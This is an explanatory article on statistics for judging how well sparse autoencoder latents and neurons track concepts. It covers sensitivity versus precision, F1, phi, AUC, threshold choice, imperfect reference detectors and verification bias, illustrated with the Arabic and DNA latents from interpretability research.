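Listing the other latents active on a missed token revealed the Arabic, base64 and Hebrew families, so it is worth doing when the unit is at fault for a miss. A latent that is active on exactly the missed tokens also shows that the model treats them differently, and its effect on the model's predictions may explain why.

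The definition of a concept can be wrong even when the proxy for it is error-free. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a latent that is active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. A computer can recognise apostrophes without error, so either the latent misses instances or "apostrophe" is too broad a label. When the researchers removed the latent from the model's computation, "s" lost more probability as the next token than any other token. The concept may therefore be closer to an apostrophe followed by "s", as in "it's". The latent might be very sensitive to that concept while missing the apostrophes in "don't" and "we're".

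Tian and colleagues raise this as a general problem for tests that start from a written description. If the latent is inactive on text that fits the description, the test may not show whether the latent is unreliable or the description is wrong.

Redefining the concept is risky because it can explain away any miss, just as removing the missed letters from the Arabic list would. A redefinition deserves more trust if it predicts something the researcher had not already seen. The tokeniser explanation for digits meets this standard fairly well, because it correctly predicts that the digit latent gives less weight to digits as the next token. The hexadecimal explanation predicts that the correlation should rise once hexadecimal strings are removed, but this remains untested.

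Reading disagreements also can't reveal instances that both the unit and the proxy miss. The DNA proxy accepts only capital letters, but some databases print sequences in lower case. If the latent were also inactive on lowercase sequences, it would agree with the proxy and nobody would read the passage. Checking the agreements is therefore worthwhile too, at least in documents where the concept is likely to occur.

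### Correlations in place of a sensitivity figure

One claim that Bricken and colleagues tried to establish for each latent was that "When the context is present, the feature is usually on." This is a claim about sensitivity, and "usually" presumably means more than half the time. But the paper gives no sensitivity figure for any of the four latents. It supports the claim with correlations and examples, and describes the Arabic latent as "relatively sensitive" and the DNA latent as "quite sensitive".

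A correlation combines sensitivity and precision in one number, so it can't replace a separate measure of each. The examples can't be used to estimate sensitivity either. The team chose those in the DNA grid by activation level, so the proportion of misses among them doesn't indicate the proportion in ordinary text.

The only number missing for calculating sensitivity to Arabic is P(active), the fraction of all tokens on which the latent is active. By Bayes' rule, sensitivity is 0.81 × P(active) / 0.0013. If the latent were active on one token in 1,000, its sensitivity would be 0.62, so it would usually be active on Arabic. If it were active on one in 2,000, its sensitivity would be 0.31. Precision would be 81 per cent in both cases. The researchers had already run the latent and the proxy over the same 40 million tokens, so they could have counted the misses directly.

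### Precision first, and what that means for a detector

Bricken and colleagues wanted to rule out units that mix unrelated concepts, so they were right to put precision first. They worried less about weak activations, reasoning that strong ones have more effect on the model's predictions, which is also reasonable if the aim is to explain the model.

These results are a poor basis for using the Arabic latent as a detector. Someone searching a collection of documents for Arabic text needs to know how much the search will miss, and the complementary latents help only if the searcher knows to include them. Weak activations also matter more in a search, because the searcher has to choose a threshold. With a threshold of 5, the latent would have a precision of 98 per cent, but it would miss every Arabic token with a weaker activation. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes the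 same point about a latent for errors in code. If that latent were used as an alarm to shut down an AI system, it would go off too often, because it is active on many things that aren't errors, and raising the threshold would let some real errors through.

In the follow-up study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues tried to show that each latent was precise and influenced the model's behaviour, but they no longer tried to show that it was sensitive. They suspected that many latents represent something more specific than their top examples reveal. If so, text chosen to fit the label would often leave them inactive. That is a fair reason to doubt the label, but a user who relies only on the label will still miss the instances where the latent is inactive.

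For some applications, misses are the main concern. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a detector of personal data for the Japanese firm Rakuten and required very high sensitivity, because avoiding false negatives was "paramount". It tried several methods, including classifiers trained on the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Such a classifier can use many latents at once, so one latent can respond to examples that another misses. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread used such classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons.

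However, combining latents does not guarantee a good detector. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained with labels directly on the model's internal activations. Latents that miss instances of their concepts may be part of the reason, but the comparison does not separate this from other possible causes, such as the autoencoder having no latent for some concepts.

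## Comparing the unit's activations with and without the concept

Bricken and colleagues summarised the match between each latent and its proxy with a single correlation. Many other statistics could be computed from the same data, but some popular ones barely change when a unit gets much worse. They are all computed from the distributions of the unit's activations on tokens with the concept and on tokens without it.

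### The two distributions

Write *a* for the activation and *t* for the threshold above which the unit counts as active. Sensitivity is the share of the first distribution that lies above *t*, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the second:

$$\text{sensitivity}(t) = P(a > t \mid \text{concept}), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate}(t) = P(a > t \mid \text{no concept})$$

Precision also depends on the prevalence π:

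$$\text{precision}(t) = \frac{\pi \times \text{sensitivity}(t)}{\pi \times \text{sensitivity}(t) + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-alarm rate}(t)}$$

For a sparse autoencoder latent, both distributions have a spike at exactly zero, because the encoder replaces every negative result with zero. In the running example, the activation is zero on 99.98 per cent of the tokens without the concept. It is also zero on 40 per cent of the tokens with the concept, and these are the instances the latent misses.

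A histogram of active tokens leaves out the spike at zero, which contains the instances the unit missed. Even with its bars coloured by whether the concept is present, it would look the same whether the unit missed 400 instances or 4,000. Adding a bar for zero doesn't help much, because the 400 misses would make up only 0.04 per cent of the bar's 999,200 tokens. It is better to draw separate histograms for tokens with and without the concept, and scale each to a total of 1. The misses then appear in the first histogram as a bar at zero with a height of 0.4.

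### Choosing a threshold

Two studies of the same unit can report very different sensitivities because they use different thresholds. The simplest threshold for a latent is zero, which needs no tuning. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known concepts, counts a latent as active whenever its activation is above zero. However, this threshold treats the weakest activations the same as the strongest, and the weakest often occur when the concept is absent. The Arabic latent's precision was only 25 per cent where it was barely active.

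Ordinary neurons' activations often have no spike at zero, so researchers sometimes mark a fixed share of inputs as active instead. Oikarinen and colleagues used the top 0.5 per cent for hidden neurons in image models. A fixed share limits the possible scores, however well the unit tracks the concept. With 0.5 per cent of inputs marked active, precision cannot exceed 0.2 if 0.1 per cent of inputs have the concept, and sensitivity cannot exceed 0.1 if 5 per cent have it.

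Researchers can also search for the threshold that gives the best score. *ConceptScope* (2025), which uses latents to look for bias in image datasets, and *AxBench* (2025), which compares ways of detecting and steering concepts in language models, both choose the threshold that maximises F1, a score defined below. The score will be too high if researchers choose the threshold on the same data they use to measure the score.

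Choosing the unit by its score makes this worse. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares latents with human-labelled attributes and assigns each attribute the latent with the highest F1. With thousands of latents to choose from, the best match for a rare attribute may score well partly by chance. *ConceptScope* guards against this by picking its latents on a separate training split.

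A high threshold can work well for detecting whether a whole passage or image contains a concept, since one strongly active token is enough. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) argues that transformers, the networks behind current language models, concentrate their reliable evidence for a concept in the highest activations. It suggests this may be less true of autoencoder latents, because the sparsity penalty could spread the evidence over more tokens.

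If the unit's activation is exactly zero on a token where the concept is present, no threshold can recover that miss, because the unit would count as active on every token if the threshold were below zero. To tell a near miss from a complete one, a researcher has to look at the encoder's sum before the step that replaces negative values with zero.

### Statistics from the four counts

Once the threshold is fixed, every token is a hit, a false alarm, a miss or none of these. The four counts are *h*, *f*, *m* and *n*, which are 600, 200, 400 and 998,800 in the running example.

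Accuracy is the share of tokens on which the unit and the detector agree:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{h + n}{h + f + m + n} = 99.94\%$$

This sounds excellent, but a unit that was never active would score 99.90 per cent.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens on which the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the number on which at least one of these is true:

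$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + f + m} = 0.67, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{h}{h + f + m} = 0.50$$

Neither formula contains *n*, so the huge number of tokens where the concept is absent and the unit is inactive cannot inflate either score. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank units in the same order.

The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here "the unit is active" and "the concept is present". Machine-learning papers often call it the Matthews correlation coefficient:

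$$\varphi = \frac{hn - fm}{\sqrt{(h+f)(h+m)(n+f)(n+m)}}$$

This formula does contain *n*, but *n* hardly affects the result when the concept is rare. Dividing the top and bottom by *n* gives

$$\varphi = \frac{h - fm/n}{\sqrt{(h+f)(h+m)(1+f/n)(1+m/n)}}$$

In the running example, *fm/n* is 0.08, which is negligible next to 600 hits, and the last two brackets are 1.0002 and 1.0004. Dropping these small terms leaves

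$$\varphi \approx \frac{h}{\sqrt{(h+f)(h+m)}} = \sqrt{\frac{h}{h+f} \times \frac{h}{h+m}} = \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}$$

The exact value is 0.6705 and the approximation gives 0.6708. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves that the two become equal as *n* grows without limit, and includes a computer-checked version of the proof. Ecologists, who measure how often two species occur together, already knew the result. Adding survey sites in swamps shouldn't make two meadow flowers seem more closely associated, since neither grows there.

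The approximation works only for rare concepts. If half of all tokens had the concept, a unit with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would have a phi of 0.65, but the square root would give 0.77.

### Statistics from the whole distributions

Some statistics use every threshold at once, or none. The values below assume that the unit's activation is always either 0 or 1.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random token with the concept has a higher activation than a random token without it, counting ties as half. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. In the running example, the hits have higher activations than almost all tokens without the concept, and the misses tie with almost all of them, so AUC is about 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. For any sparse unit with few false alarms, AUC is close to (1 + sensitivity)/2.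 It therefore adds almost no information beyond sensitivity, and it makes the unit look better, since a unit that misses 90 per cent of instances still gets 0.55.

The precision-recall area is the area under a plot of precision against sensitivity. Here it is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.45, where 0.001 is the precision of a unit that is active on everything. If real activations varied and the hits were all stronger than the false alarms, the area would be 0.60. It could not be higher, because the misses would still have zero activation. For sparse units, the result also depends on how the area is calculated. A program that joined the last two points of the curve with a straight line would add about 0.15 that no threshold could achieve.

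The mean activation difference is the average activation on tokens with the concept minus the average on tokens without it. Here it is 0.60. In real units, it depends on the scale of the activations. A latent that activates at 10 on 30 per cent of instances gets the same value as one that activates at 5 on 60 per cent.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. Let P₁ be the distribution of activations with the concept, P₀ the distribution without it, and M their average. With H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, in bits,

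$$\text{JSD} = H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P_0)$$

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the running example it is 0.39. Researchers often take the square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.63 here. Neither measure shows whether activations are higher with or without the concept, so a unit that was active exactly when the concept was absent would also score 1.

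### What happens when the concept is rare

The next table compares the running example with two worse units. One has ten times as many false alarms as the example, which lowers its precision to 0.23. The other has half the example's hits and half its false alarms, which lowers its sensitivity to 0.30 but leaves its precision at 0.75.

| Statistic | Running example | Ten times the false alarms | Half the sensitivity |
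|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.94% | 99.76% | 99.92% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Phi | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

AUC, the mean activation difference and the Jensen-Shannon distance all fall when the unit misses more instances, but they barely change when it produces 1,800 more false alarms. They give equal weight to the activation distributions with and without the concept, although there are 999 tokens without the concept for every token with it. A false-alarm rate of 0.002 therefore scores almost the same as a rate of zero, even though it means that most of the unit's activations are false alarms.

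F1 also becomes less sensitive to false alarms if the test data contain too many instances of the concept. If half of the tokens had the concept, the running example and the unit with ten times the false alarms would both have an F1 of 0.75. *AxBench* therefore reports F1 twice, once with the concept in half of the passages and once after adding 3,600 passages without it, which lowers the share to about 1 per cent.

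Researchers often recommend precision-recall curves over ROC curves for rare concepts. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that people reading ROC plots misread what a high specificity implies when negatives far outnumber positives.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this advice as a general rule. They prove that AUC weights all false alarms equally, while the precision-recall area divides the false-alarm rate at each threshold by the share of inputs above that threshold, so false alarms among the highest activations lower it most. They argue that whether this is desirable depends on the purpose, not on rarity alone. When misses are the more serious error, a statistic should reward improvements among low activations, which the precision-recall area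 rewards least.

They also show that the precision-recall area favours groups in which the concept is more common. In one simulation, 5 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another were positive. Repeatedly choosing the change that most improved the overall precision-recall area helped the first group much more, and in one version of the experiment it made the second group's results worse. Researchers who use this area to choose a latent may similarly end up with one that responds well in the kind of text where the concept is common and poorly elsewhere.

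This is a good argument against relying on the precision-recall area alone, but it doesn't make AUC a good test of a label. The table shows that a unit can be wrong three times out of four and still have an AUC of 0.80.

### What the Arabic correlation implies

The formula for phi makes it possible to estimate a sensitivity that Bricken and colleagues did not report. The Arabic latent had a precision of 0.81 and a correlation of 0.74 with the proxy. If the correlation were a phi coefficient, then

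$$\text{sensitivity} \approx \frac{0.74^2}{0.81} \approx 0.68$$

This is only a rough illustration, because the team correlated the yes-or-no proxy with the latent's graded activation. For a rare concept and a unit that is rarely active, the graded correlation is approximately

$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}} \times \frac{\text{mean activation on hits}}{\text{root-mean-square activation on all active tokens}}$$

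The root mean square is the square root of the average squared activation. The fraction equals 1 when every active token has the same activation. It drops when the hits vary in strength, and rises when the false alarms are weaker than the hits. Both are probably true of the Arabic latent, so the two effects would partly cancel. Suppose half of the hits had an activation of 2, the other half had 6, and the false alarms were close to zero. With a precision of 0.81, the fraction would be 0.99, and 0.68 would be nearly right.

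The correlation also sets a minimum for sensitivity that doesn't depend on such guesses. When the concept is rare and the latent is rarely active, *r* cannot exceed the square root of sensitivity, and it equals that only if all hits are equally strong and false alarms are negligible. The Arabic latent's correlation of 0.74 therefore requires a sensitivity of at least 0.74², or about 0.55, so the latent can't have been active on only a third of Arabic tokens. This supports the claim that it is "usually on" in Arabic text. For the DNA latent, the correlation of 0.80 gives a minimum of 0.64, but only for the unbroken sequences that the proxy recognises.

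A correlation of 0.74 puts no useful upper limit on the share of Arabic tokens that activate the latent, because a latent that was active on every Arabic token, but with very uneven strength, could also have this correlation.

### Testing the statistics with wrong labels

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 statistics by checking whether each one gives a lower score to a label that is clearly wrong. The extra-labels test, described earlier, adds the concept label to random inputs until twice as many have it, which imitates a description that is too broad. The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the inputs that have it, which imitates a description that is too narrow.

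Their real units came from image models and from the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. In the language models, they used output neurons that each predict one of the 500 most common tokens, because each neuron's correct label is known exactly. They also simulated ideal units that matched their concepts perfectly, with the concept present in 0.01 to 49.9 per cent of inputs. A statistic passed if, in both tests, it fell by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90 per cent of units, real and ideal alike.

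The paper reverses other names as well as "precision" and "recall", so its "inverse AUC" is AUC as defined above. The table gives both sets of names and the percentage of units whose score fell, with real units before the slash and ideal units after it.

| Statistic | Name in Oikarinen and colleagues | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | correlation | 99.4 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 | passes |
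| Cosine similarity | cosine | 99.5 / 100 | 99.3 / 100 | passes |
| F1 | F1-score | 93.7 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 | passes |
| IoU | IoU | 93.6 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 | passes |
| Precision-recall area, predicting activity from the concept | AUPRC | 95.6 / 100 | 99.5 / 100 | passes |
| Precision-recall area, predicting the concept from activity | inverse AUPRC | 99.2 / 100 | 95.6 / 89.5 | borderline |
| Sensitivity | precision | 45.7 / 0 | 99.8 / 100 | fails |
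| Precision | recall | 98.7 / 100 | 0 / 0 | fails |
| AUC | inverse AUC | 52.8 / 60 | 100 / 100 | fails |
| Mean activation difference | MAD | 59.8 / 60 | 99.3 / 100 | fails |
| Accuracy | accuracy | 23.8 / 60 | 70.4 / 69.7 | fails |
| Correlation on top and random samples | correlation (T&R) | 87.8 / 100 | 60.3 / 43.6 | fails |

Only the five statistics marked as passing passed. The precision-recall area defined earlier, which measures how well the activation predicts the concept, narrowly failed. It failed only on ideal units whose concept was present in about half of all inputs, so the failure is no reason to avoid it for rare concepts.

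Sensitivity fails the missing-labels test because it doesn't fall when the concept is too narrow. In the running example, removing half of the labels at random would leave about 500 labeled instances, and the unit would be active on about 300 of them. Its sensitivity would still be 0.60, while its precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.375. The same thing happens with meaningful categories. The unit for pets also has a sensitivity of 1 to dogs and to brown dogs, so someone who looked only at sensitivity could keep narrowing the description without lowering the score.

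AUC and the mean activation difference fail for a related reason. When half of the labels are removed, the 300 unlabelled hits count as false alarms, but they are too few among almost a million tokens to change either score much. For ideal units, AUC fell by an average of 0.17 when the concept was present in half of all inputs, but by only 0.0003 when it was present in one in a thousand.

This insensitivity can be useful when the labels are incomplete. If researchers generate images of a concept and treat every image in an ordinary dataset as a negative, some of the negatives will contain the concept too. This will hardly affect AUC, but it will lower F1 because the unit's correct activations on those images will count as false positives. Oikarinen and colleagues make this point but advise against relying on statistics like AUC alone.

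Correlation fails when it is calculated on a sample of top-activating and random inputs, and this affects a lot of earlier work, including the automated score that Huang and colleagues criticised. The test used 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. In the running example, the 25 strongest tokens would probably all have the concept, and the 25 random ones would probably all be inactive tokens without it. The correlation in the sample would then be 1, although it is 0.67 over the whole text. Bricken and colleagues, and Templeton and colleagues, scored their automated labels with a version that correlates ranks instead of values, which also failed.

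Errors in real descriptions are not random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated both tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using real categories from a dictionary of word meanings. They replaced the correct label with its largest subcategory or its smallest parent category. The five statistics passed again.

Passing shows only that a statistic reacts to a bad label, so the team also compared how well the statistics identify the right label. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate concept and measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked highest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, the passing version of the precision-recall area at 0.84, and F1 and IoU at 0.81. Sensitivity alone scored 0.80 and precision alone 0.67. Graded statistics may have an advantage because a yes-or-no cutoff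 discards information, and no single cutoff suits every neuron. But most of these units were output neurons, and hidden units may behave differently.

Cosine similarity resembles correlation, but it has the further weakness of not subtracting the average activation first. When the team added 1 to every activation in one model, which doesn't change what the units respond to, cosine similarity's score dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while correlation did not change.

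### Comparing distributions across several concepts

All of these statistics compare one concept with everything else. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, asked more broadly how well a unit's activations separate several concepts from one another. They argue that a unit may be active on many concepts while the strength of its activation still distinguishes them. For example, a latent might have activations around 20 on business news and around 60 on sports news. A yes-or-no measure would count it as responding to both, but a threshold of 40 would separate sports news from business news.

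The team used two language models, Gemma-2-2B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, along with published sparse autoencoders for each. Five datasets supplied the concepts, which were parts of speech, types of named entity, news topics, emotions and encyclopedia categories. For each unit, the researchers estimated the distribution of activations for each of the *k* concepts in a dataset. They then calculated a Jensen-Shannon divergence for all *k* distributions together, giving each the same weight, and scaled it to run from 0 to 1:

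$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(P_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

Pᵢ is the distribution for concept *i*, and M is the average of all *k* distributions. A layer's score is the plain average of D over its units. L0 in the table is the average number of latents active at once.

| Units | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia categories | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
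| Gemma neurons | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gemma, about 16,000 latents, L0 of 116 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemma, about 65,000 latents, L0 of 93 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek neurons | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek latents | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The latents scored higher than the neurons in every comparison. When two Gemma autoencoders had the same number of latents, the sparser one always did better. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders separate concepts better than the models' neurons do.

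They also tested whether the separability score predicts how selectively a concept can be suppressed. They suppressed the activations associated with one concept and measured how much more the model's accuracy fell on that concept than on the others. Across both models, this selectivity had a correlation of 0.77 with the separability score when they suppressed activations partially, and 0.66 when they set whole units to zero. Some of this correlation must come from the overall gap between neurons and autoencoder latents, because the calculation pooled the two. The result would be more convincing if the correlation also held among the autoencoders alone.

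The main problem with using this score to detect misses is a special rule that gives a unit a score of 1 whenever all of its activations belong to a single concept. A latent that is active on 1 per cent of sports articles and on nothing else gets a perfect score, although it misses 99 per cent of sports articles. If the distributions included the zeros, the latent would score 0.07 in a comparison between sports and one other topic.

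The rule may also exaggerate the autoencoders' advantage. It can only benefit units that are inactive on most inputs, and every unit counts equally in the average, however rarely it is active. A latent that was active on a single article in the dataset would add a perfect score. Sparser autoencoders are likely to have more of these latents, which could explain part of the link between sparsity and separability.

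Estimating the distributions is another source of error. The team used histograms, and two histograms drawn from a few examples can look well separated by chance. This, too, would raise the scores of rarely active latents the most. These errors don't show that the conclusion is wrong, since the gap is large and appears in both models, but the score doesn't measure how much of any concept a latent covers.

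### Which statistics to report together

A study is most useful to readers if it publishes the four counts and the threshold that produced them, because readers can then calculate sensitivity, precision, prevalence, F1 and phi themselves and don't have to guess what the study means by "specificity". In the running example, the study would report that in a text of 1,000,000 tokens, at a threshold of zero, the unit was active on 600 of 1,000 instances, and 600 of its 800 activations were correct.

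Sensitivity and precision should always appear together, because too narrow a description can inflate sensitivity and too broad a description can inflate precision. A combined score such as F1 or phi is convenient for ranking many units, but it can't replace the two separate measures. The running example has an F1 of 0.67, and so does a unit that is never wrong when active but misses half of all instances, though someone who wants to use a unit as an alarm would treat the two very differently.

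If the activations are graded, the correlation between activation and concept is also worth reporting, as are the histograms of activations with and without the concept, including their spikes at zero. A curve of precision against sensitivity lets readers choose a threshold for their own purpose. Each estimate should have a confidence interval, especially sensitivity, which often depends on few instances.

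## Detector errors, rare concepts and sampling

All of these statistics treat the detector as error-free. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a new test against an older one that is sometimes wrong, which they call an imperfect reference standard. Their formulas apply here too, with the unit as the new test and the detector as the older one.

### False positives make a unit look worse

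The apparent sensitivity is the share of the detector's positives on which the unit is active. It can differ from the true sensitivity, *s*, because some of those positives don't contain the concept. Let *v* be the share that do, and let *f* be the unit's false-alarm rate. Splitting the positives into real and false ones gives

$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{detected}) = v\,P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept, detected}) + (1-v)\,P(\text{active} \mid \text{no concept, detected})$$

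Now suppose that the unit's and the detector's errors are independent given the concept. Among tokens with the concept, the unit is then just as likely to be active on those the detector misses as on those it finds, and the same holds for correct and incorrect verdicts on tokens without the concept. The two probabilities on the right become *s* and *f*, so

$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = v s + (1-v) f, \qquad s = \frac{\text{apparent sensitivity} - (1-v) f}{v}$$

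*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives the same relation from patient counts. In one example, the correction raises sensitivity from an apparent 0.76 to 0.91.

The error can be very large when the concept is rare. At a prevalence of 0.1 per cent, a text of 1,000,000 tokens contains 1,000 instances. Suppose the detector finds all of them but also wrongly marks 999 other tokens, or 0.1 per cent of the rest. Then *v* is 1,000/1,999, or about 0.50. A perfect unit would be active on only half of the detector's positives, so it would appear to miss half of all instances. The unit in the running example would have an apparent sensitivity of 0.30 instead of 0.60.

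The next table gives the apparent sensitivity of a perfect unit, assuming that the detector finds every instance.

| Prevalence | Detector wrongly marks 1% of other tokens | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

A detector must therefore make far fewer errors than there are tokens containing the concept. The base64 proxy, which also accepted hexadecimal strings, may not have met this requirement. Human labels can also fall short. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to mark images containing clear concepts such as lizards, and found that about 13 per cent of their answers were wrong. If a concept occurs in one image in 1,000, a worker with that error rate would wrongly mark about 150 images for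 every correct one. If three workers with independent errors all marked an image, the chance that it contained the concept would still be only 23 per cent, rising to 93 per cent with five workers.

The easiest way to estimate *v* is to read a random sample of the detector's positives. The sample has to come from the text used to measure sensitivity, because *v* depends on prevalence. On a test set where half the tokens had the concept, the detector in the worked example would have a *v* of 0.999. Researchers who have read the sample can also skip the formula, keep only the confirmed instances, and count how many activate the unit. This removes the detector's false positives, but the instances it missed are still left out of the count.

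### Shared misses make a unit look better

If the detector's misses are independent of the unit's, they don't affect apparent sensitivity, because the instances the detector finds are still a fair sample. The misses do lower apparent precision, as happened with the DNA proxy. But a detector usually misses the harder instances, such as unusual wordings, and the unit may miss those too. Suppose the detector in the running example finds only 700 of the 1,000 instances, including all 600 that activate the unit. Apparent sensitivity is then 600/700, or 0.86, while true sensitivity is 0.60.

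The size of this bias depends on how strongly the two sets of misses overlap. Let *d* be the detector's sensitivity, and let *c* be the covariance, which is the probability that an instance is both detected and active, minus *s* × *d*. Then

$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept, detected}) = s + \frac{c}{d}$$

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference test detects only half of infected patients but gives no false positives. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80 per cent also appears to have a sensitivity of 80 per cent if the two tests' errors are independent. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 in infected patients, the new test's apparent sensitivity rises to 96 per cent.

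Shared false positives inflate agreement as well. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier with a true sensitivity of 0.80 and a reference standard that was wrong in 10 per cent of cases, at a prevalence of 10 per cent. The apparent sensitivity was 0.50 when the errors were independent and 0.94 when the classifier repeated the reference's errors. In another simulation, a classifier no better than a coin toss had a phi coefficient of up to 0.65 because it shared the errors in the reference labels, 30 per cent of which were wrong.

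The crowdsourcing study shows how such errors could enter interpretability research. It compared five methods of labelling neurons in two image models. The winning method chose its labels using SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. The study also used SigLIP to help interpret the workers' answers, so SigLIP's mistakes could have favoured that method. On the second model, the method's average correlation was 0.24, against 0.19 for the runner-up. When Oikarinen and colleagues interpreted the answers without SigLIP, the scores were 0.15 and 0.12. The method still won on both models, but by less. SigLIP had also influenced which images the workers saw, so even this comparison was not fully independent of it.

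The formula for *s* can't correct for shared errors. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* simulated correlated tests and found that every correction method it tried performed poorly, because all were designed for independent errors.

One way round the problem is to use the detector only to estimate prevalence. Researchers can then get precision from reading active tokens and calculate sensitivity with Bayes' rule, as before, so how the detector's errors relate to the unit's no longer matters. The detector's own errors still distort the prevalence, but Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978. If *p* is the share of tokens the detector marks and *e* is its false-alarm rate, then

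$$p = d\pi + e(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{p - e}{d - e}$$

In the worked example, *p* is 0.001999, *e* is 0.001 and *d* is 1, which gives the correct prevalence of 0.001.

When the concept is rare, the correction is only reliable with a very accurate value of *e*. If researchers estimated *e* as 0.0015 instead of 0.001, the corrected prevalence would be half the true value, and if they estimated it as 0.002, the corrected prevalence would be slightly negative. In a sample of 1,000 concept-free tokens, the detector would make about one error, so the estimate of *e* could easily be wrong by that much. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which 5.3 per cent of pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure was 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the test's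 false-alarm rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the same correction to language models that grade answers. They show that researchers can reduce the uncertainty by dividing the human labels unequally between positive and negative examples. For a rare concept, nearly all the labels should go to text without the concept, because errors there matter most.

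### Improving the detector

The most direct remedy is to read the disagreements, as in the case studies. In the worked example with a perfect unit, all 999 disagreements would be the detector's mistakes, and a reader would notice this within a few minutes. But correcting labels only where the unit and detector disagree can raise the scores, because each correction turns a disagreement into an agreement while errors they share go uncorrected. This is another reason to read some of the agreements.

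Tian and colleagues show a good way to do this without telling readers whether the unit was active. They showed people 62 generated passages that had failed to activate a latent, mixed with 24 real activating passages and 16 passages written for other latents. People judged 79 per cent of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's activating examples, against 83 per cent of the real ones. This is strong evidence that most of the misses were genuine. However, the passages for other latents were an easy control because those latents were chosen at random. Passages about closely related concepts, such as melons for a watermelon latent, would have tested the readers' judgement more.

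A second detector helps if it works differently from the first. If two detectors each wrongly mark 0.1 per cent of concept-free tokens, and their errors are independent, both will mark only one such token in a million. Requiring both to agree would raise *v* from 0.50 to 0.999. It would also discard every instance that either detector missed, so the remaining instances would be easier than average. Accepting a positive from either detector recovers some hard instances but adds false positives. In the typhoid example, the new test's apparent sensitivity was 96 per cent when compared with a single reference test and 53 per cent when compared with a composite of two. Its true sensitivity was 80 per cent, so the composite gave the worse estimate.

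A stricter detector cut-off involves a similar trade-off. Suppose it reduces the false positives from 999 to 10 but also loses 300 of the 1,000 instances. Then *v* rises to 0.99, but the measured sensitivity now describes only the clearer instances. Calculating sensitivity at several cut-offs is useful because a rise at stricter cut-offs means that either false positives or hard instances are dropping out. Reading a sample of the dropped tokens will show which.

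### Verification bias

In medicine, patients who test positive often go on to have a definitive examination, while those who test negative usually do not. A study that uses only the examined patients will overestimate the test's sensitivity, because it includes few of the people whose disease the test missed. This is called verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54 per cent of 112 studies in major medical journals.

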